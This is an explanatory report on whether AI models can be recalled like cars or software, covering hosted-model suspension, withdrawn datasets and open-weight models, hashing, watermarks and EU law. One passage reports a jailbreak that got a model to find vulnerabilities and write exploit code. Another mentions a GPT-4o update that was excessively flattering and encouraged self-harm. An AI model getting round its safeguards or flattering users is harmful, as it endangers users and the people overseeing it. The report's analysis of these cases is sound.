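Car makers can repair some software faults over the air, by sending an update through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. According to Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026), the first widely recognised recall of this kind was in 2014, when Tesla corrected voltage fluctuations that could cause fires. Owners don't have to visit a workshop, and *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) notes that they often don't notice the change.

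Recalls fixed by over-the-air update very probably have higher completion rates than those that need a workshop visit, but the size of the difference is unknown. The industry website Envorso says their completion rates are significantly higher than those for dealer repairs, in line with what NHTSA officials told GAO. But neither NHTSA's 2025 study nor the agency's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* gives separate rates for the two kinds of remedy. The study mentions over-the-air updates only as one of the features that lead the agency to classify a recall as high risk.

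Even an accurate completion rate for over-the-air recalls would be easy to misread, because cars that can receive updates tend to be new, and owners of new cars respond well to any recall. If the rate were 98%, it would be 37 points above the 61% for all recalls by the major makers, but only 14 points above the 84% for recalls in which no car was more than three years old. Most of the apparent benefit would come from the cars being newer.

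The figures would also depend heavily on a few makers. In 2024, Tesla recalled more vehicles than any other brand, but Ford had by far the most recalled vehicles that needed a workshop visit, according to The Auto World 360's *2024's Most Recalled Brands* (2025). A completion rate that pools all vehicles with an over-the-air remedy could therefore reflect Tesla's influence more than the effect of the method.

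Sorting recalls into over-the-air and dealer repairs is also a problem. Envorso counts a recall as over-the-air if the remedy description in NHTSA's data contains "OTA", "over the air" or "over-the-air", and assigns all others to dealers. This is a reasonable way to count recalls, but a maker may update some cars remotely and ask owners of the rest to visit a dealer. NHTSA's single total for that recall would then combine the two groups.

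A fairer study would compare software recalls by the same maker, for cars of similar age, at the same quarterly report. It should also record when the remedy became available. An update needs no spare parts, so it may be ready sooner than a mechanical repair, which is a separate advantage from sparing the owner a trip.

Some cars will still miss the update or get it late. *ScalOTA* (2023), which proposes sending updates through places such as charging stations, notes that delivery is slow because cars aren't always switched on.

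### Switching off a hosted model

The developer of a hosted AI model has more control over it than Samsung has over its phones or Tesla has over its cars. A phone or car that misses an update keeps working as before, but a hosted model works only when the developer's or provider's servers process a request. If those servers stop processing requests, all use through that service stops at once.

Users of a hosted model have no copy to return, and the service has to generate each new answer. Withdrawing the model therefore ends all access through the service, with no need for a separate recall.

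Anthropic, a US AI company, had to make such a withdrawal in June 2026. On 9 June, it had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

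On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of his letter in News Times (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off US citizens. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and the company announced the shutdown the same day. Its other models remained available.

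Unlike a toaster maker that doesn't know who its customers are, Anthropic could reach every user, but it couldn't identify the ones the order covered. Better records might have let it cut off fewer people, though they would not have made the shutdown more complete.

### How the suspension ended

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

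Anthropic responded that, in its own tests, less capable models, including its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if the tests were right, the shutdown did little to keep that information from attackers, who could have used another model.

Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, he allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

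| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to trusted partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Approved organisations can regain access |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, but not yet available | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Access restored |

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and users got the model back on the 19th day. Bove (2026) rounds this down to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services first and said it would restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

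Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead.

The new classifier resembles an over-the-air repair, except that nobody could keep using the old version. Anyone who returned to Fable 5 in July got the new safeguards automatically, whether or not they had heard about the problem. So the repair reached every user of the service, although the 99% figure means it didn't completely fix the fault.

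### Was the suspension a recall?

"Suspension" describes these events better than "recall". A vehicle recall starts with a safety finding, whereas Lutnick acted under export-control law, which restricts the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. He used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of these controls on AI models unprecedented.

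The legal grounds also had little to do with product safety. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreign nationals of every country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review reports that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of the export-control agency told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

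The law may not cover access to a hosted model. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a user who gets an answer to a question never sees the model's weights or source code, so the developer may not have "released" any technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on these grounds. The Commerce Department could reply that people can use the answers to copy the model's abilities.

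The suspension is still useful evidence about what a developer can do, since the technical steps would be much the same after a proper safety finding. It is weaker evidence about how an AI model recall would work, because nobody had published a standard that Fable 5 had failed, so outsiders had no standard to check the new classifier against.

### What a shutdown can't reach

Switching off the servers ends access to the model through them, but it doesn't affect anything that has already left them, just as clearing a shop's shelves doesn't remove the meat from people's freezers.

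Stolen weights would be the most serious gap in the developer's control. A thief with suitable computers could run the model without the developer's servers, so a shutdown would cut off paying customers but not the thief. The June events didn't test this because they involved a jailbreak rather than a theft.

Saved outputs also remain after a model is withdrawn. Fable 5 was available to the public for about three days before the suspension, and users kept whatever text and code it had written for them. The Amazon researchers' report had already described the vulnerabilities the model found, and the shutdown could not erase those findings. If a model has given someone dangerous instructions, withdrawing it prevents further questions, but that person still has the instructions.

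People can also distill a model, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training another model to imitate its answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted its models' abilities this way. The new model may be less capable than the original, but the original developer doesn't control its weights.

Shutting a model down quickly can limit distillation by cutting off its answers before anyone has collected enough to train their own model. People who already have enough answers can still finish training their model, train another from the same answers or pass them on to someone else.

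## What happens to freely copied files after they are withdrawn?

Freely copied files usually stay in use after their makers withdraw them, sometimes for years. Nobody can calculate a completion rate because there is no register of holders or count of copies. But researchers have measured how long people kept using withdrawn datasets and flawed software, and part of what happened to several withdrawn AI models is publicly visible.

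### Withdrawn research datasets

AI researchers train and test models on shared datasets, which, like model weights, are files that people can download and pass on. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) studied the later use of three collections of images of people. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos from Duke University's campus, had withdrawn them in April 2019, after critics raised concerns about how they had collected the images and how others were using them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, remained available.

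A citation doesn't prove that a paper used a dataset, so the researchers had to read the papers. They first listed each dataset's derivatives, their term for edited or relabelled versions and for models trained on the data. They then searched Semantic Scholar for papers that cited the dataset or a derivative. One researcher read about 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and recorded which had used the data. In this sample, 65% of the papers for MS-Celeb-1M had used it, compared with 41% of those for DukeMTMC.

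| After the April 2019 withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Available on two sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020 papers, in the 20% sample | 54 | 73 |

After DukeMTMC was withdrawn, the researchers could no longer find the original anywhere. Yet the 2020 papers used it more often than MS-Celeb-1M, whose original was still easy to get. Most of the continued use came through derivatives such as DukeMTMC-ReID, a cropped version for testing whether software can recognise the same person in different videos. Researchers used this version much more than the full dataset, so removing the original did little to stop them.

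Multiplying the sample by five gives roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC in 2020. Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were missing from their list, and they didn't count use outside published research. However, some papers published in 2020 may describe experiments from before the withdrawals. The counts also don't show how many people would have used the datasets if the creators had left them online, so the withdrawals may still have reduced use.

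Neither dataset had a clear recall notice. The MS-Celeb-1M website contained only filler text, and Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed the data "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking research rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. The official copies of both licences also disappeared, which mattered because the MS-Celeb-1M licence banned redistribution and allowed only non-commercial research. Of the 21 repositories where Peng and colleagues had found models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, only three carried the same non-commercial restriction.

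Scientific journals publish retraction notices, but these often don't reach existing copies of a paper. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of papers for training language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that about a third were in it. For 79% of those it checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. But in another sample, the online research index OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. Someone working from a saved copy may therefore miss a retraction that they would probably see in a current index.

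### The cleaned re-release of LAION-5B

The withdrawal of the LAION-5B dataset was closer to a recall, because its makers asked holders to act and later offered them a remedy. The dataset is an index of about 5.8 billion links to captioned images, compiled for research by the non-profit LAION. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. LAION took the dataset offline, along with all the derivatives it knew of and could reach, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links.

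On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B. LAION had removed the 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Thiel. People with an old copy could clean it without downloading the whole dataset again by deleting every entry missing from the new index. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

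Like a repair kit for a cot, this remedy works only if holders apply it, and publishing it doesn't show how many did. LAION was urging laboratories to switch from the old version eight months after the withdrawal, so it evidently thought some still had it.

But LAION's dataset contained links rather than images, so when a website deletes an image, the link stops working in every copy of the dataset, including copies that LAION doesn't know about. LAION thought it very likely that more than half of the 2,236 links were already dead. A model developer wouldn't have this advantage, because model weights don't depend on outside websites.

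Dead links do not affect images that people have already downloaded or models they have already trained. LAION-5B's creators had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks, but developers trained many commercial models on it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). Cleaning the dataset did not change those models.

### Flawed software that stays in use

Software libraries are another useful comparison, because developers build them into their own products and pass on any flaws. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. On 10 December 2021, its maintainer, Apache, disclosed a critical flaw known as Log4Shell and released a fix. If an attacker got a program to record a specially written line of text, Log4j could fetch and run the attacker's code. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022) cites a Google estimate that the flaw affected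 about 17,000 packages on Maven Central, a public store of Java software.

*Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) measured how quickly the fix for Log4j spread. The researchers mapped the dependencies between libraries on Maven Central and counted a library as still affected if its latest version depended on a vulnerable version of Log4j, either directly or through another library.

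The share still affected fell to 65% within three months but took 308 days to reach 50%. If it had kept falling at its initial rate, it would have reached 50% in about five months. The study calls the 308 days a "half-life", but the share would not necessarily halve again in the next 308 days, because the decline was slowing.

They also looked at 973 fairly popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used the affected part of Log4j. Fifteen months after the disclosure, 392 of them (40%) still relied on a vulnerable version. The share of running programs that attackers could break into may be different, because some of the projects may have been abandoned and a program can include the library without running the dangerous part. The data end in April 2023, so they don't show how many vulnerable copies remain in 2026.

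Part of the delay came from how developers specify the libraries they need. In about 99% of cases on Maven Central, they name one preferred version, so they don't get the fixed version automatically. Many also get Log4j indirectly, through another library, and may not know they have it. Of the new releases that were still vulnerable, 94% included Log4j indirectly, and their developers often had to wait for someone else to update first.

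Most flaws get far less attention than Log4Shell did. When the researchers collected their data, 59% of the Java vulnerabilities in the study still affected more than half of the libraries that depended on the flawed code. Only about 9% had disappeared from the latest version of all of those libraries.

Announcing that a product is obsolete may prompt even fewer people to switch. Log4j's maintainers ended support for version 1.x in 2015. *Do Developers Depend on Deprecated Library Versions?* (2025) found that about 34% of projects kept using 1.x afterwards and only 11% moved to its successor.

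Attackers also kept trying to exploit the flaw in Log4j. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) found attempts from 2021 to 2025 using a system that monitors and answers unsolicited internet traffic, according to a summary in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The attempts suggest that attackers still expected to find unrepaired copies, but don't show how many systems remained vulnerable.

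Most Log4j users had good reason to install the fix, because it did the same job and protected their own servers. Many delayed because of the effort, because they didn't know about the problem, or because they feared breaking something else. Someone with a copy of a withdrawn model may have no replacement, or only one without the feature they want, and the danger may fall on someone else, such as a person whose voice the model can imitate. The Log4j figures therefore show how slowly people can respond even when they broadly agree with the maker. Some holders of a withdrawn model will want to keep the original however easy it is to replace.

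### Withdrawn open-weight models

Runway, a New York company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it partly on LAION-5B, and Stanford researchers had found that an older, lightly filtered version was the most popular model for making explicit images. Days before the removal, the researcher David Evan Harris had asked Runway why the model was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. ABC News did not report any attempt by Runway to contact people who already had the model.

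Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained easy to find. Around the time of the removal, a user uploaded a 15.2-gigabyte archive of Runway's files as *sd1.5backup*. Another re-upload, Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, includes a file with the same hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) as Runway's original. Comfy-Org says it keeps the model for technical and accessibility reasons, such as testing old models, so people who preserve a withdrawn model don't necessarily intend harm. When the user aki0327 asked for access to Runway's deleted page in July 2025, someone directed them to another copy. DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page still offered the model as an online service in September 2025.

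Microsoft withdrew its language model WizardLM-2 much faster, within hours of releasing it in April 2024, because the developers had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The developers apologised on Hugging Face and promised to release the model again after the test, but their message did not ask anyone to delete copies. The commercial host OctoAI had launched the model just before Microsoft withdrew it. In *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI reported its own tests and still invited readers to try the model.

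Microsoft also withdrew part of VibeVoice, a system that can generate up to 90 minutes of speech in up to four voices. It released the system on 25 August 2025 and had removed the code and some of the models by 4 September, when users created a public backup. The next day, Microsoft (2025) explained that people had used VibeVoice in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. This general statement on the project's page gave no instructions to people who already had a copy. An earlier version said that Microsoft had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", which Microsoft could not guarantee for copies outside its control.

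Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice was also incomplete, since its own page for a smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still online in August 2026. In December 2025, Microsoft released another small model with built-in voices. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied the voice samples in a form that users could not easily replace with their own recordings, and anyone who wanted a custom voice had to contact the developers. But people who had the earlier model could keep using it without this safeguard.

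Unlike a car recall, a model withdrawal that is announced in advance can increase the number of copies, because people have time to make more. In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai decided to remove models designed to generate images of real people, after pressure from payment companies. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Users organised an archive on the chat platform Discord and shared software for transferring models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that hundreds of members of the Discord group were still finding and re-uploading them.

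Delisting a file, or removing it from a public hosting platform, can still reduce access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the release of model weights irreversible, but says that removal from platforms is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. The size of that barrier depends on what other copies are available. When the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 page went missing, people only had to ask on a forum to find another copy. A less popular model might be harder to find, especially if the developer removed it before many people had downloaded it.

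### Downloads, copies and users

These cases show that the withdrawals were incomplete, but not what share of the copies people deleted. Failing to find a public copy doesn't prove that a file is gone. Peng and colleagues found no public copy of the original DukeMTMC, but researchers who downloaded it may still have it.

Download counts don't solve this problem, partly because each covers only one page. In July 2026, ZXC172's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, a re-upload of Comfy-Org's copy, showed three downloads in the previous month. That count excludes anyone who got the model from another page, and people who had downloaded it in 2022 had no reason to do so again. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads at all for at least one converted version.

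Even a perfect count of copies wouldn't show how many people could still use a model. In a hypothetical withdrawal, 10,000 holders have one copy each. One of them is a hosting company that offers the model to 50,000 customers, and the others keep their copies to themselves.

| Who deletes their copy | Completion rate by copies | People who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone except the hosting company | 99.99% | 50,000 customers |
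| Only the hosting company | 0.01% | 9,999 other holders |

A 99.99% completion rate can leave five times as many people with access as a 0.01% rate if the remaining copies are on large hosts. This can't happen to the same extent with cars, because each car carries only a few people at a time. Getting a few large hosts to withdraw a model could cut off more users than persuading thousands of individuals to delete their copies, though those individuals would still have the file.

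## Which steps of a recall exist for an open-weight model?

A developer can usually cut off much of the public supply of an open-weight model, but the later steps of a recall are partly or wholly missing. Nobody has a full list of who holds copies, and a holder who promises to delete a file can rarely prove they did. The table compares each step with its nearest equivalent for a consumer product.

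| Step | Consumer product | Open-weight model | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the product | Serial, batch or vehicle number | File hash, watermark or comparison of weights | Altered copies |
| Find the holders | Vehicle register, registration card or purchase record | List of people who requested the download | Anyone who got a copy from someone else |
| Stop supply | Shops and distributors | Hosting platforms and companies that run the model | Direct sharing between users |
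| Give notice | Letter, email or public announcement | Email to known recipients, or a notice on the model's page | Holders who never return to the page |
| Offer a remedy | Repair, replacement or refund | Safer version | The old version still works |
| Verify the result | Returned or repaired unit | Check of public pages and services | Private copies |

### Recognising the model

A file hash reliably identifies exact copies of a model. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Identical files always have the same code, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. If a developer published the hashes of a withdrawn model's files, a hosting platform could find every unchanged copy in its storage, including renamed ones.

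A search by hash finds only exact copies of a model file, because changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different hash. It misses versions that people have altered for ordinary reasons, such as storing the weights less precisely to use less memory (quantization), converting the file to another format, or training the model further on their own data (fine-tuning).

A hash is also less informative than a vehicle identification number, because all identical copies of a file share one hash. A platform can use a match to identify the model, but not to learn who downloaded it or how many other copies exist.

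A watermark, a hidden mark that the developer builds into the weights, could work more like a serial number. For example, the model might respond unusually to a secret prompt, or its weights might contain a faint pattern of added noise. If every recipient got a differently marked copy, the mark in a leaked copy would identify its original recipient. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that some marks in the weights are hard to remove, but that distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Marks in a model's output can become undetectable after routine changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or quantization.

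Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to work out whether one descends from the other, and it doesn't require a mark in either model. Researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone, and to test whether two models came from separate training runs.

| What someone did to the model | Search by hash | Heritage inference |
|---|---|---|
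| Copied or renamed the file | Finds it | Finds it |
| Fine-tuned it | Misses it | Can often link it to the original |
| Merged it with other models | Misses it | Largely unsolved |
| Trained a different kind of model on its answers | Misses it | Largely unsolved |
| Disguised its origin deliberately | Misses it | Needs more robust methods |

Casper and colleagues say that mapping a whole platform this way would take millions of comparisons. A recall should need far fewer, because the platform only has to compare the withdrawn model with each of the others, and each comparison takes little compute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000.

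False matches could be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Suppose 500 of those 200,000 models are derivatives of the withdrawn one, and a test detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 475 derivatives and 1,995 unrelated models, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The platform would need a second check before it removed any models.

These tests require access to a model's files, so a platform can run them on the files it stores but not on copies held on private disks. When a company runs a model on its own servers, outsiders see only the model's answers. Casper and colleagues mention a 2025 method that might help in such cases because it infers a model's heritage without access to its weights.

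### What a gated download records

Some developers keep a register of the people who download their models. On Hugging Face, a developer can gate a model, requiring people to log in and request access before downloading it. The developer can get a list of requesters with their usernames and email addresses, and can also ask about their employer or intended use. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Hugging Face holds the account records. Anyone can download an ungated public model without logging in.

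Gated downloads are much better than product registration cards at collecting users' contact details. Most buyers never return the card, but everyone who downloads a gated model from its official page has to give the developer some contact details, though these may be false or out of date.

However, the register covers only the first recipients. One of them may give the file to a colleague, upload it elsewhere without a gate, or publish a derivative. Registration cards have a similar weakness when families hand down their cots, but a cot has only one owner at a time. Someone who shares a file still has it, so the register can be correct about the first holder and miss many others.

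In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, but the model leaked online within weeks. Meta could not use its list of applicants to identify the people who downloaded the leaked copy.

Platforms could extend the register by requiring re-uploads and derivatives to keep the original gate, and by using hashes and heritage inference to find those that didn't. Platforms and developers would then have a more detailed record of who holds which model, which some researchers and companies would object to. The register would still not cover files that people exchange outside the platforms. NTIA's *Background*, part of a 2024 report by a US telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, where users download files from one another rather than from a central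 server.

### Platforms, cloud providers and private disks

Several kinds of company stand between a model's developer and its users, and each can stop a different part of the supply.

| Who has the model | Rough equivalent in a product recall | What withdrawal there achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting platform | Shop | Ends new downloads from its pages |
| Company that runs the model for customers | Hire firm | Ends use through its service |
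| Cloud provider whose customers run the model | Owner of a rented warehouse | Ends use on its computers, if it can find the model |
| Private individual or company | Home | Nothing, unless the holder acts |

One page on a hosting platform can supply any number of copies of a model, while a shop has limited stock, so removing the page may prevent far more downloads than clearing a shop's shelves prevents sales. The developer can take down its own page in minutes and ask the platform to remove other pages that offer the model.

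Delisting can therefore be almost complete while private copies remain untouched. Suppose a model is on 20 public pages and 50,000 private disks, and the developer gets 19 of the pages removed but no private copies are deleted. The delisting rate is 95%, the deletion rate among private holders is 0%, and the rate for all copies together is about 0.04%. Unsold stock inflated the overall rate in the heater example, but here the two rates are only useful separately, because the overall rate counts a page that supplies thousands of people as a single copy and so makes delisting look almost worthless.

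The size of the model determines how much companies can control. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running a reduced-precision version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B requires at least eight specialised chips costing about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. The original version needs 11 chips. Few individuals can afford this, so most people who want to use such a model have to rent computers or pay a company that runs it. But a personal computer can run a small model with 8 billion parameters.

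NTIA makes a similar point about takedown requests, since large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the United States could ban a dangerous open-weight model by acting against platforms such as Hugging Face and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore companies, and proposes cooperation with other countries, especially China.

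The argument is weaker for cloud providers. A company that sells access to a model knows which model it is running, but a provider that rents out computers may not. To find out, it would have to inspect its customers' files or require customers to declare what they run. Businesses with confidential data would have reason to resist inspection.

European regulators already work through distributors for some AI products. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The same day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were limiting the spread of apps that do this, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These were questions about apps rather than orders to remove model weights, but a regulator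 could approach model platforms similarly.

### Why would a holder switch?

A developer can email everyone on a gated model's access list and put a notice on the model's page. The volunteers behind Drupal, a free system for building websites, have a more developed procedure for software flaws. According to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by Drupal's founder on dri.es, the project's security team keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready, then publicly advises site owners to upgrade.

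Model developers could copy the timing by telling the main platforms first, getting the public pages removed, and only then announcing the withdrawal. People would then have less time to rush to make copies, as they did after Civitai gave advance notice. The method works less well if the danger is what malicious users could do with the model, because they would also learn from the announcement which model to look for.

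Once holders know about the recall, they need a reason to act on it. For ordinary users, the most promising reason is a safer replacement that does the same job. When OpenAI found that an April 2025 update to its hosted model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, it restored the previous version for everyone without having to persuade them. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company could not have replaced on other people's computers.

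Even if the replacement is good, a company that has fine-tuned the old model would have to repeat the training and testing on the new one.

People who hold a copy of a model have little reason to switch when it loses support. Solaiman and colleagues list stable, independent access to the same version as a benefit of running a model locally. A model may eventually become awkward to use as the software around it changes, but that could take years, and other people can keep the software compatible.

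Licence terms could require holders to stop using a model after a recall, but many existing licences don't. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy the model. A developer could license its next model on terms that end when it announces a safety recall, but it would still have to find anyone who kept using the model. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

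Legal liability is probably a stronger incentive for businesses, which have money to lose and may face audits, disclosure in lawsuits or complaints from staff. Its effect on a private individual depends on the chance of getting caught. Australia could refuse to register a car with an unrepaired airbag because owners have to renew the registration, but people with a model on a private disk never have to present it to anyone.

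### Can anyone prove deletion?

An owner who returns a faulty heater no longer has it, but sending a model's weights back to the developer only creates another copy. The nearest equivalent to a return is deletion, which the developer usually can't observe.

A holder could sign a statement, send a screenshot or let an auditor watch the deletion. But they could already have copied the file to a backup, another computer or an external drive. To prove that no copy remained, the auditor would have to examine every place where one could be stored.

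Cryptography can help prove that someone has a file, but not that they don't have it. A developer can send a holder a random string and ask for the hash of that string combined with the model file. Only someone with access to the file can calculate the right answer, so a correct reply proves possession. A wrong or missing reply doesn't prove that the person lacks the file, because they could have it and refuse to calculate the hash.

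One way round this is to encrypt the weights before release and allow them to run only on secure hardware that holds the key. If the hardware later destroyed the key, the remaining copies would be useless. Casper and colleagues consider a related approach, hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure machines. They doubt it would suit more than niche uses, since it needs specialised equipment that many users don't have. They point out that a model locked in this way isn't open-weight in the usual sense.

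Without such hardware, a developer can verify only part of a recall. It can check whether a public page is gone, whether a company still offers the model to customers and, if a contract allows it, what is on a business's servers. These checks leave out private holders, as FSIS's checks on shops do after a meat recall. Signed statements of deletion are still useful because a business that lies in one takes a legal risk, but a developer should report them as promises rather than confirmed deletions.

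### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a law that lets a regulator demand the recall of an AI model. The Act's definitions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, distinguish withdrawal from recall much as product law does. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain off the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it.

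Both definitions refer to an AI "system", meaning a working product such as a chatbot, rather than the model inside it. The power over models is in a different part of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, so a model that only imitates voices might not qualify.

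Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk (one that could affect health, safety or society on a large scale), the provider can offer to reduce it. The Commission may then make that offer binding and take no further action, so even a serious case may end without a recall.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. To do so, it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious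 damage.

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the EU's AI law exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but not models with systemic risk, even if their weights are public. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transition period.

### What a recall order could achieve

The provider of a hosted model could comply by switching off access. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, Article 93 gives the Commission power over the provider but not over everyone with a copy. The Commission could presumably require the provider to remove its own pages, ask other hosts to do the same, email people who registered for access, publish the files' hashes and offer a safer version. The article doesn't give the provider a way to delete files from other people's computers.

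The Act's definition of recall makes this gap harder to see because it depends on what a measure aims to do, not on how many copies it reaches. The Act does not state that the same meaning applies to models. If it does, a provider that made a serious effort could have carried out a "recall" even if few holders deleted their copies.

The definition also refers to products supplied to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the same reading, a provider could leave hobbyists out of the recall. But a hobbyist's copy is identical to a company's, and either can be used to make copies for other people.

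Re-uploads are another weak point. Article 93 mentions only providers, and the Act's definition of "distributor" covers a company that makes an AI system available, so a platform that hosts someone else's copy of a model might fall outside a request to the developer. Someone who publishes a derivative under their own name might count as a provider, but the Commission would need to deal with them separately. The Act also defines the market as the EU market, so a provider might comply there and leave the download page open to the rest of the world.

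The implementing regulation contains the beginnings of an effectiveness test. The Commission may reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested turn out to be ineffective. But the provision includes no method for measuring effectiveness, and for an open-weight model, the result would differ greatly depending on whether the Commission counted public pages, active users or all copies.

### Has the Commission used the power?

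No request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission has used an earlier step, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first such request to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

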